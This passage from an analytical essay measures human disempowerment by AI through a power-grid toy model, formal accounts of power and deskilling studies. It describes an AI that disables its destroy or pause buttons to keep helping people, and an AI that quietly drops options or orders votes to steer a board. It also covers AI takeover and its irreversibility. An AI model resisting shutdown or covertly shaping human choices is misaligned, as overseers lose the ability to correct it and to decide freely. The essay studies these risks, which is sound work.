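In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve important collective problems in people's favour. The author gives the example of local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Better diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit themselves first, and the weaker ones might refuse any deal for fear of losing power later. The author is unsure, and says the answer depends on the empirical question of whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

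Another objection is that people could keep their influence through property and law, as retired people live on savings and pensions. This works only if the law continues to bind AI systems that are more capable than the people it protects, and if human owners don't gradually lose their capital to better investors. One could also object that none of this is new, because large organisations have long ignored many people's interests. But those organisations still needed some people to run them, which gave those people something to bargain with.

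These objections are about how much losing a human veto would matter, not whether humans would lose it. If an aligned AI always supplies what people want, they would never need the veto. People who doubt that AI will be reliably aligned, or that alignment is enough, have more reason to care about losing it.

It also matters how easily humans could recover a lost ability. A critic in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects certain conditions to make complete disempowerment unlikely, such as AI systems being aligned well enough to avoid egregious lying. But the critic concedes that if one of these conditions were lost, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore.

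An analyst can test whether a loss is permanent by adding outcomes with long deadlines to the list. Suppose humans can train new restart crews within two years, whatever the AI does. "Power returns within a day" is then an AI veto, but humans can still force "power returns within three years". If the AI can also prevent the training, both outcomes are AI vetoes.

### How the list changes the result

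One can also easily manipulate the share by choosing different deadlines. Suppose a manual restart takes three days and a restart with the AI's plan takes half an hour. If the listed outcomes are power returning within an hour, a day and a week, humans can force only the last, and the share is 2/3. If the deadlines are instead an hour, a week, two weeks and a month, the share is 1/4, even though the grid, the crews and the AI are the same.

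Logically linked outcomes cause a similar problem. If "power is restored" moves into the AI veto class, so does every reachable outcome that includes it, such as "power is restored and the trains run". If the list has ten such outcomes, the count includes the same loss ten times.

But removing all linked outcomes would discard information. Suppose humans have one repair crew, which can reconnect either the hospital or the waterworks, and the AI can reconnect whichever one the crew leaves. Humans can force either "the hospital has power" or "the waterworks has power", but not both at once, so the combined outcome is an AI veto. A list with only the two single outcomes has a share of 0, even though humans depend on the AI if they need both.

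One could try to avoid choosing a list by counting all possible sets of results. In the original power failure, humans can force five of the eight sets and two are AI vetoes, so the share is 2/7, or about 0.29. A slightly finer description of the same situation distinguishes a slow restoration with an unused AI plan from one with no plan.

| | AI supplies the plan | AI withholds the plan |
|---|---|---|
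| **Humans restart manually** | slow, plan unused | slow, no plan |
| **Humans follow the plan** | fast restoration | continued blackout |

There are now sixteen sets. Humans can force seven, the AI can veto six, two are undetermined and one is out of reach. The share has nearly doubled to 8/15, or about 0.53, although nobody has gained or lost any ability to restore power. Counting every set avoids having to choose a list, but the share then depends on how finely we choose to describe the results.

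Weights can reverse a comparison. Suppose a town can automate its services in two ways. Under the first, humans can no longer guarantee power for the hospital. Under the second, they can no longer guarantee street lighting or a heated swimming pool. All three outcomes remain reachable. With equal weights, the share of outcomes that humans can no longer guarantee is 1/3 under the first option and 2/3 under the second, so the second looks worse. If the hospital has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first looks worse. Most people would presumably prefer the second set of weights, but they may disagree about less obvious cases.

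The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with the last year when crews could restore power manually, "restored" has moved from "humans can force" to AI veto, which is a loss. But suppose the crews would have retired without successors even if there had been no AI. Nobody could then have restored power without the AI, so it has moved "restored" from out of reach to AI veto, which is a gain. A before-and-after table shows that a class has changed, but not whether the AI caused the change.

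### Comparisons that don't depend on the list

The class of a precisely described outcome doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Adding an outcome to a table of moves leaves the other entries unchanged, but it may raise or lower the share. The table is therefore a better basis for comparison, even if people disagree about which outcomes belong in it.

There is also a limit to how much rewording an outcome can change the result. Suppose "power returns within a week" moves from "humans can force" to AI veto. By monotonicity, humans could also force a return within any longer period before the change, and they can't force one within any shorter period after it. A critic who proposes a different deadline can therefore dispute how far the loss extends, but not that there was one.

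Some comparisons of shares hold for all positive weights, provided the same outcomes are reachable in both futures. If every outcome that humans cannot force in the first future is also one they cannot force in the second, and the second has at least one more such outcome, the share is higher in the second. If humans can force one outcome only in the first future and another only in the second, the weights determine which share is higher. The town's two automation plans are of this kind, so choosing between them requires a judgement about what matters more.

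A useful report would therefore state the baseline and list each outcome with its exact wording and deadline, its class before and after, and whether humans had a veto before and after. The counts in the table of moves can serve as a summary if lost guarantees and new possibilities stay separate.

If a single figure is required, the fraction of formerly guaranteed outcomes that humans can no longer force is safer than the dependence share. In the example with twelve outcomes, this fraction is 0 out of 6 in one future and 3 out of 6 in the other. But it does not change when the AI takes over the switchgear, so the human veto still needs its own column.

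## How do other accounts of human power judge the same shifts?

At first, crews could restart the power grid by hand. Then they retired, and humans needed the AI's plan to restart it. Finally, the AI took over the switchgear. The AI gained a veto over "Power is restored" when the crews retired, and still had it after taking over the switchgear.

Accounts of power from social choice theory, AI safety, logic and philosophy judge these two changes differently. None of them covers this grid, so applying their definitions to it takes some interpretation.

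### Who belongs to the decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) count coalitions instead of outcomes. In social choice theory, a coalition is *decisive* for a choice if it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

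For the grid, we can treat H and A as single members and read "decisive" as "able to force". The minimal coalitions for restoring power are then {H} and {A} while the crews have their skill, {H, A} after they retire, and {A} once the AI controls the switchgear. Their composition shows both changes, including the one that leaves the dependence share at 1. Their size alone would be misleading, because it rises from one to two and then returns to one, although humans still cannot restore power alone.

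Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI can reduce human agency:

- *Human disenfranchisement*: fewer humans take part in decisions.
- *AI enfranchisement*: AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- *AI agenda control*: AI systems shape which alternatives reach the humans who decide.

People can lose their votes without any outcome moving between the four classes. Suppose a five-person board decides by majority vote whether to restart a grid, then loses two seats because an AI now does the preparatory work. The minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two, but humans still decide, so no outcome changes class.

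Giving AI systems the vote eventually changes the class, but only in a single step. The table shows what happens if AI systems that always vote together take over the five seats one at a time. There are always ten minimal coalitions, because any three votes pass a motion.

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Average number of humans in a minimal coalition | Control profile of "the motion passes" |
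|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | humans decide |
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 | humans decide |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | humans decide |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | the AI decides |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | the AI decides |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | the AI decides |

An analyst who counted coalitions would notice the trend two seats before humans lost their majority. But the average falls by the same amount at each step, even though only the third seat changes who can pass a motion. The coalition counts are better as a warning, while the control profile is better for showing what humans have already lost.

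Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas. If every decisive coalition has to include a human, humans can stop any motion by all voting no, but they may still be unable to pass one. If the board has three AI members and now needs four votes, both sides have to agree. In Coleman's terms, the requirement protects the human power to prevent action but not the power to initiate it.

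In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives several reasons why this state would be hard to reverse. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

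These reasons assume that the coalition consists of AI systems, but a human dictator would also be a single minimal coalition that is decisive for everything. Under the four-way scheme, this wouldn't count as a loss, because the dictator belongs to H. So to tell whether humans have lost power to AI or most humans have lost it to one person, one has to know who is in the coalition as well as the structure of the end state.

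### Options that never reach a vote

Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes. The AI casts no vote, and humans may never learn which options it has left out.

Suppose an AI screens restart plans for an all-human board and sends it two, either of which the board can choose. If the AI drops every plan that reconnects the hospital first, an analyst who lists outcomes from the board's discussions won't include "the hospital is first", and nothing on the list will change class. If the analyst had listed that outcome before the screening began, it would have moved from "humans can force" to AI veto.

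The list therefore has to come from a source other than the AI's menu. An old list helps with options people already knew about, but it can't include a plan that only the AI has found and chosen not to mention.

Even a complete list may fail to reveal agenda control. Suppose the AI only sets the order of votes. The board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
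|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital first | waterworks first | trains first |
| 2 | waterworks first | trains first | hospital first |
| 3 | trains first | hospital first | waterworks first |

A majority prefers the hospital plan to the waterworks plan, the waterworks plan to the trains plan, and the trains plan to the hospital plan. If the board votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the third, the AI can get any of the three plans chosen by setting the order of the votes. To get the hospital plan, for example, it puts the waterworks plan against the trains plan first. The waterworks plan wins and then loses to the hospital plan.

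All three plans are still in the class "humans can force", because any two members could carry a plan by voting for it every time. The AI picks the winner by choosing the order of votes, which works only because each member votes for the plan they prefer in each round. The scheme doesn't capture this power because it treats humans as one coalition that can coordinate. Counting the members of decisive coalitions wouldn't reveal it either, unless the model also includes the AI's choice of order.

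### How many goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggest building AI systems that try to increase human power, which requires measuring it numerically. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised measure from axioms. In their model, a *goal* is a set of states the person might want the world to be in, and the AI doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has.

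For each goal g, they define the person's capability C_g(s) at a state s. It is 1 if g already holds at s, and 0 if events have ended without g. Otherwise,

C_g(s) = γ × (the expected value of C_g at the next state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of goals attained later. C_g is therefore a discounted probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, given how the AI and other people are expected to behave. The person's power at s is

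I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham regard ζ = 2 as a natural choice. A person who can choose freely among k different goals, each certain to succeed at once, has log₂ k bits of power.

The main axioms behind the second formula are:

- *Neutrality*: it doesn't matter which goals have which chances, only how often each chance occurs.
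- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
- *Reliability*: power increases if some of the chance of attaining a less attainable goal shifts to a more attainable one.
- *Delay*: multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
- *Composition*: power adds up across independent situations.

Neutrality, the rule about unreachable goals and two technical conditions together imply a sum with a separate term for each goal. Reliability makes each term grow faster than the chance of success, the delay axiom makes it a power of that chance, and composition yields the logarithm. The axioms for C_g allow more possible forms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one that fits.

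This approach distinguishes cases that the four classes group together. Suppose a manual restart works with probability p, a restart with the AI's plan always works, and the operators can also leave the power off. Whether p is 0.99 or 0.01, restoration is undetermined because humans cannot force it if the attempt may fail, and the AI cannot block it if the attempt may succeed. But if the AI withholds its plan and we ignore delays, the person's power is log₂(1 + p²) with ζ = 2. This is about 0.99 bits when p is 0.99, almost a full yes-or-no choice, and about 0.0001 bits when p is 0.01.

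The four classes can separate these cases only if the outcome includes a probability threshold. The goal-based measure doesn't need one, but it has no point at which a high chance becomes a guarantee, which matters if a single failure would be disastrous.

For the grid, let the possible goals be the three end results: slow restoration, fast restoration and blackout. Treat humans as one person who knows what the AI will do, and ignore delays. The measure then gives:

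| Stage | AI cooperates | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| With manual skill | 1 bit (slow or fast) | 1 bit (slow or blackout) |
| Without manual skill | 1 bit (fast or blackout) | 0 bits (only blackout) |
| AI controls the switchgear | 0 bits (only fast) | 0 bits (only blackout) |

If the AI cooperates, goal-based human power stays the same when the crews retire and falls when the AI takes over the switchgear. The dependence share rises from 0.5 to 1 when the crews retire and stays at 1 afterwards. The measures differ because goal-based power depends on what the AI is expected to do, while forcing depends on what humans can get whatever it does.

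Neutrality also contributes to this result. When the crews retire, humans lose the option of a slow restoration but gain the option of ensuring a blackout. The formula values the two options equally, although most people would rather have the first.

This result also depends on the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, so "blackout" must be included. If the only goals were "restored" and "fast", a cooperative AI would leave humans with 1 bit at all three stages, even after they lost all control over the switchgear, because the formula counts a goal as attained even if the AI would have brought it about anyway.

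### Expecting the worst and measuring the likely

The 2025 version treats the AI in both ways. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose their actions cautiously, as if the AI will take the action worst for their goal unless it has ruled that action out, but the power score uses the AI's actual behaviour. In a single exchange without chance, a perfectly rational person's cautious estimate of success is 1 exactly when the person can force the goal.

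This gives the AI a reason to make commitments. While the crews have their skill, a person who wants a fast restoration has no guaranteed way to get it, so they have no reason to choose the plan over a manual restart. If they choose at random and the AI would supply the plan, they succeed half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(1 + 1/4), or about 0.32 bits. If the AI commits to supplying the plan, their power rises to 1 bit. A binding commitment also removes the AI's veto, because withholding the plan is no longer one of its options, so the goal-based measure and the four classes agree here.

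The accounts disagree when humans want to switch the AI off. The 2026 paper analyses an AI that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most values of the model's parameters, an AI that tries to increase human power disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently end its help to people. It enables the pause button unless it expects people to press one of the buttons too often, or unless people have much more power with its help than without it. People who rely on the AI more are therefore less likely to be able to pause it. In the four-way scheme, the AI in this model can veto the outcome "the AI is destroyed", and it uses that veto to increase human power.

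Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce such dependence by forcing the AI to assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even try to minimise human power. In the grid example, the AI would then give some weight to the cases in which it refuses, so it would have a reason to preserve the crews' manual skill.

Their measure also reflects how power is distributed among humans, which is not visible when all humans are treated as a single coalition H. They combine the power of individuals so that losses to the weakest count most, with a parameter ξ controlling how strongly. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it. With ξ = 2, for example, unlimited gains for three others would not be enough. An AI that made a few people very powerful and left everyone else without choices would therefore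 score badly, even if all humans together could still force as much as before.

But a measure based on what each person can attain may miss what people can do together, such as when a crew restarts a grid that no single operator could. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define the power of groups in the same way.

### Influence that serves no goal

*Empowerment*, an older measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't refer to goals. It treats a person's actions as signals and the resulting states as the received message. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, roughly the number of bits the person could send to somebody who sees only the resulting states. Someone with four buttons that each reliably light a different lamp has 2 bits of empowerment. The goal-based measure also gives 2 bits if each lamp is a goal.

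Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice, goal-based power is at least as high as empowerment if every result is a goal, ζ = 1 and the person is perfectly rational. Suppose one button always turns a lamp on and another turns it off half the time but otherwise leaves it on. Goal-based power is log₂(1 + 1/2), or about 0.58 bits, while empowerment is about 0.32 bits. The proof doesn't cover people who make mistakes, because mistakes reduce goal-based power but not empowerment.

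The choice of measure affects how many options an AI should offer. An AI that tries to increase empowerment offers as many as it can. Goal-based power, with ζ = 2, is highest at eight options if a person is nine times as likely to pick the intended option as any other given option. Beyond eight, the added errors reduce goal-based power more than the added choice increases it.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects empowerment and goal-based power through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the possible goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them, goal-based power implies a minimum amount of goal revelation. Goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. Two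 of the paper's examples show that neither relation holds in reverse.

In one example, a person has three moves and four possible goals, and a robot determines which controls work. If the robot activates a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each move. That gives eight options per move and 9 bits of empowerment over the three moves, but the person cannot attain any goal. If the robot activates the controls for the goals, the person can attain all four but has only about 3.7 bits of empowerment.

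The other example has two goals. With a working interface, the person has a 90% chance of attaining the goal they pursue. A scrambled interface swaps the effects of pursuing each goal, so the person never attains the one they want. An observer who knows about the swap can identify the person's goal equally well in both cases, so revelation is the same.

In the four-way scheme, each goal in the switchboard example is an AI veto whichever controls the robot activates, because the robot could have done otherwise. The scheme therefore doesn't distinguish a helpful robot from an obstructive one, while goal-based power doesn't reflect that the helpful one could stop helping. If the controls in the scrambled interface always worked but were swapped, humans could still force either goal by using the control meant for the other, even if they didn't know about the swap, but their goal-based power would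 be low until they found out.

The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and compared which state each measure ranked best for the person. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best in 57.8% of environments, while goal revelation and the minimum implied by goal-based power agreed in 41.8%.

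### Benefactors and dangers

Li and Lorini's *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* takes a third approach, adding preferences to coalition logic to define when one coalition could help or harm another. A strategy is *strongly beneficial* for a group if every course of events it allows is among the best possible for each member, and *strongly harmful* if every one is among the worst. A coalition is a *potential benefactor* of a group if it has a strongly beneficial strategy for that group, and a *danger* to the group if it has a strongly harmful one.

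They assume that each agent can compare any two complete courses of events from a given state, and that its preferences between them don't change over time. They also assume that no agent is indifferent between all the courses, and that each agent has a best and a worst one.

For the grid, suppose humans prefer a fast restoration to a slow one and a slow one to a blackout.

| Stage | Is the AI a potential benefactor of humans? | Is the AI a danger to humans? |
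|---|---|---|
| With manual skill | no | no |
| Without manual skill | no | yes |
| AI controls the switchgear | yes | yes |

While the crews still have their skill, the AI can guarantee neither a fast restoration nor a blackout, because humans may restart manually. After the crews retire, the AI can guarantee a blackout by withholding the plan. Once it controls the switchgear, it can guarantee either result. The two labels distinguish all three stages, but neither the dependence share nor the class of "restored" does.

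They are closely related to the four classes. The AI is a danger to humans exactly when "humans avoid the worst" is an AI veto. Li and Lorini use a similar idea to translate their language into standard logic. They write ⟨⟨C:B,D⟩⟩Xφ for "C has a strategy that benefits everyone in B, harms everyone in D and makes φ true at the next step". The translation adds two new basic statements for each agent, "this agent benefits" and "this agent is harmed". The formula then becomes

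⟨⟨C⟩⟩X(everyone in B benefits ∧ everyone in D is harmed ∧ φ).

Two conditions keep the new statements consistent with the assumptions about preferences. First, all agents acting together must always be able to benefit any given agent, and also be able to harm it. Second, no agent may benefit and be harmed at once. The original formula is true in some model if and only if the translated formula and these conditions are true together in some model. Deciding whether a formula has such a model is therefore no harder than it is for coalition logic or ATL.

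Li and Lorini's main example has three robots. One has the goal of reaching a charging station in the room to its left or right, and the other two guard the doors to keep it out. Together, the guards are a danger to the first robot because they can block both doors forever. The first robot is not a danger to the guards at first, but if one of them lets it through, it can stay in the room and ensure that they fail. Connecting the AI to the switchgear is like opening the door, because a choice by humans gives the AI a power it didn't have before.

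The strong definitions can give odd results because they depend on the best and worst outcomes. Suppose humans in the grid without skilled crews gain a third option, a reckless restart that is sure to burn down the substation. The fire is now the worst outcome. The AI can still guarantee that power stays off, but it can no longer guarantee the worst outcome. It therefore stops counting as a danger in the strong sense, even though the new option makes humans no safer.

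Disagreement among humans has a similar effect. Suppose an AI can cut off either the hospital or the waterworks, and some people most fear losing the hospital while others most fear losing the waterworks. The AI has no strategy that is worst for everyone, so it is a danger to each group but not to both together.

Li and Lorini also give weaker definitions. A strategy is *weakly harmful* if nothing it allows is better for the group than anything it excludes. While the crews have their skill, withholding the plan is weakly harmful, because it rules out only the fast restoration. The weaker definition captures a partial loss better, although a strategy that rules out nothing counts as both weakly harmful and weakly beneficial. The logic uses only the strong definitions.

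Li and Lorini call a strategy harmful if it brings about a bad outcome. A rival view compares the outcome with a default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. If the default is a world without the AI, an AI that withholds its plan after the crews have retired leaves people no worse off, since they couldn't have restored power anyway. Under Li and Lorini's definition, the AI is still a danger. The same choice of default separates withdrawing a contribution from obstructing something humans could do alone.

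### An AI veto that is never used

Under all these definitions, an agent can be dangerous without ever doing harm. Philosophers disagree about whether people lose something merely by being subject to power that nobody exercises. Bales (2024) discusses this dispute in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. *Domination* means that someone has illegitimate power over you. *Incapacitation* means that you lose the capacity to build a good life. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

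Losing the manual restart is a small step towards incapacitation, because people need electricity for much of ordinary life. If AI systems ran all important institutions, not just this grid, and humans could no longer influence them, that would be disenfranchisement. Domination is harder to identify from a table because a game form doesn't include legitimacy.

Bales also distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the ability to do things. Domination requires someone to be dominated, but one agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. Bales's example is a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich, while others become healthier. An outcome's shift from out of reach to AI veto is a gain of this kind.

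But even such a veto can give the AI power-over without reducing people's power-to. If only the AI can supply a drug, it can demand something from people in return, even though nobody could have had the drug without the AI.

Suppose the AI always supplies the restart plan and never asks for anything. On the view that Bales traces to Philip Pettit, having power over someone means being able to control them, whether or not anyone uses that ability. Robert Sparrow applies this view to AI and argues that we should want to avoid even potential domination. By that standard, the AI's perfect record doesn't show that people are free from domination, because they have electricity only as long as the AI keeps cooperating.

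The opposing view starts from cases where power over others seems harmless, such as Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses this power to develop their skills and careers, so it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them. On this view, what matters is whether the power is legitimate, which may depend on consent and on whom it benefits.

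Benefit could require that power be exercised for the sake of the people subject to it, or only that they end up better off. An AI that supplies electricity only because it needs people to maintain its data centres could meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Bales prefers the stronger condition, under which an AI pursuing its own aims could dominate people even while making them better off.

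Bales sides with neither Pettit and Sparrow nor their critics. He thinks potential domination is quite likely if AI systems become capable enough and control important economic and military systems, so he concentrates on whether they would actively use their power. He gives several reasons why they might not. Force invites retaliation, and peaceful trade may be an easier way to benefit from human work. AI systems that are far more capable than humans may also have little to gain from controlling them. These are reasons to expect fewer refusals, but the AI systems would still have the veto.

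Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate the question of whether humans have lost an ability from the question of whether the AI now dominates them. The use of the veto has no bearing on the first question. The second depends on legitimacy, so the answer could differ between two grids with identical tables.

Pettit and Sparrow seem right that a good record is not enough, because the people who rely on an AI may have no way to respond if its behaviour changes. A veto can also affect them before the AI uses it, since operators who know that the AI could withhold its plan may avoid decisions that might provoke it. Neither a game form without preferences nor a count of the AI's refusals can show this effect.

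But the coach example shows that being able to block an outcome is not enough for domination either. The players can presumably leave the team or complain to someone who can replace the coach. If people could likewise retrain crews or switch to another AI whenever they wanted, their continued reliance on this one would look more like consent. The formal language can express that condition as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F[H]φ, which means that, whatever the AI does, humans can eventually regain the ability to force φ. If they can't, they have no way to withdraw from the arrangement, even if they agreed to it at the start.

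## What evidence could place real outcomes in these classes?

The power grid tables were invented, so their cells determine the class of each outcome. For a real grid or hospital, someone has to find out what belongs in the cells. The obvious experiment is to remove the AI and see whether people can still achieve the outcome. Researchers have done this with doctors, school students and online volunteers, although none of them aimed to classify outcomes by who can force or block them.

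### What a test without the AI can show

Removing the AI tests only one thing the AI could do, which is to be absent, whereas a choice that forces an outcome has to work against everything it could do. The difference matters if the AI can also obstruct, as in this version of the invented grid:

| | AI supplies the plan | AI is absent | AI locks the switchgear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans restart manually** | slow restoration | slow restoration | continued blackout |
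| **Humans follow the plan** | fast restoration | continued blackout | continued blackout |

Suppose engineers disconnect the AI for a day, a fault occurs, and the crews restart the grid by hand. Their success fills in only the middle cell of the top row. Humans still can't force "restored", because a connected AI could lock the switchgear.

A failure can be misleading too. If the crews wait for a plan that never comes and nobody attempts a manual restart, the blackout doesn't show whether a manual restart would have worked. Only failures in which people used the options they had are evidence that humans can't force an outcome.

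If chance plays no part and the AI could choose to be absent, the possible results mean the following:

| Result without the AI | Classes ruled out | Classes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| People succeed | out of reach | humans can force; AI veto; undetermined |
| People fail, but left some options untried | none | all four |
| People fail with every option | humans can force; undetermined | AI veto; out of reach |

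After a complete failure, the tester can turn the AI back on. If the outcome then occurs, it is an AI veto.

Success is much stronger evidence if humans can disconnect the AI whatever it does, before it can do lasting damage. Humans can then force restoration, because disconnecting the AI and restarting by hand restores power whichever action the AI chooses. But the off switch needs a separate test, because an AI that lets engineers switch it off during a test may not let them do so in a dispute.

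### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. It doesn't control the instrument, and clinics can leave it off, so it can do little to obstruct the doctor.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre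 because the doctors were still getting used to the software.

Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI's introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When the doctors used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the rate before its introduction.

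Whether this amounts to a change of class depends on the rate a hospital requires. If we treat the three percentages as exact and consider only whether the AI is on or off, we get:

| Required detection rate | Unassisted, before (28.4%) | Unassisted, after (22.4%) | With AI, after (25.3%) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | met | met | met | stays "humans can force" |
| 25% | met | not met | met | humans can force → AI veto |
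| 28% | met | not met | not met | humans can force → out of reach |

With 648 examinations, the 22.4% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the data can't show whether the doctors would meet a 25% requirement without the AI.

It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that doesn't rule out every other difference. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more of the patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually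 good period.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is a growth of any kind, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

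| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 inexperienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **6 experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they used the AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, an AI might be able to block the outcome "doctors meet the standard on the first day without AI", while humans can force the outcome "doctors meet it within a few months".

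The Norwegian result doesn't exclude a moderate loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last periods is 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also made no significant difference to these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. Among the inexperienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and any skill the group gained from more than a year of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

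A longer study raises the same difficulty. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of Okumura and colleagues reassuring, because unassisted detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to get better or worse for other reasons.

### Mathematics after AI access ends

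A randomised experiment is better at ruling out other causes because it compares people who used AI with similar people who didn't over the same period. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly a thousand high school students. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

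The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the researchers assigned whole classes at a school in Turkey to one of the tutors or to neither. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with or without AI, and everyone then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

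Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, an estimated loss of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the group without AI averaged 0.321. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

The students with GPT Base probably learned less from their practice because they asked for answers instead of working them out. The Polish doctors, by contrast, may have lost a skill they already had. Suppose the outcome is "this student passes without AI". A student who would have learned to pass but didn't has never been able to force this outcome, so a before-and-after table of moves would show no lost guarantee. Comparing these students with similar students who never had AI can reveal the missing ability.

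These students also had a reason to try, since the exam affected their grades, so their lower scores are better evidence of reduced ability than scores on a test with nothing at stake. But in surveys, students with GPT Base did not report having learned less or done worse. An assessor therefore can't rely on people's own view of whether they could manage without AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took AI away after a much shorter time. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the correct solutions already in its instructions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

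| Experiment | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second fraction experiment. The first experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weaker participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment corrected this flaw by checking everyone's ability before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

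About half the gap in each fraction experiment comes from extra skipping, and the rest comes from wrong answers. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, and wrong answers had no penalty. Some may have skipped problems they could have solved, leaving an option unused. Others may have skipped because they expected to fail. So these experiments show that people did worse without AI, but not how much worse they would have done if the result had mattered to them.

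How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants with access said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. The group that asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, even though they started with similar scores.

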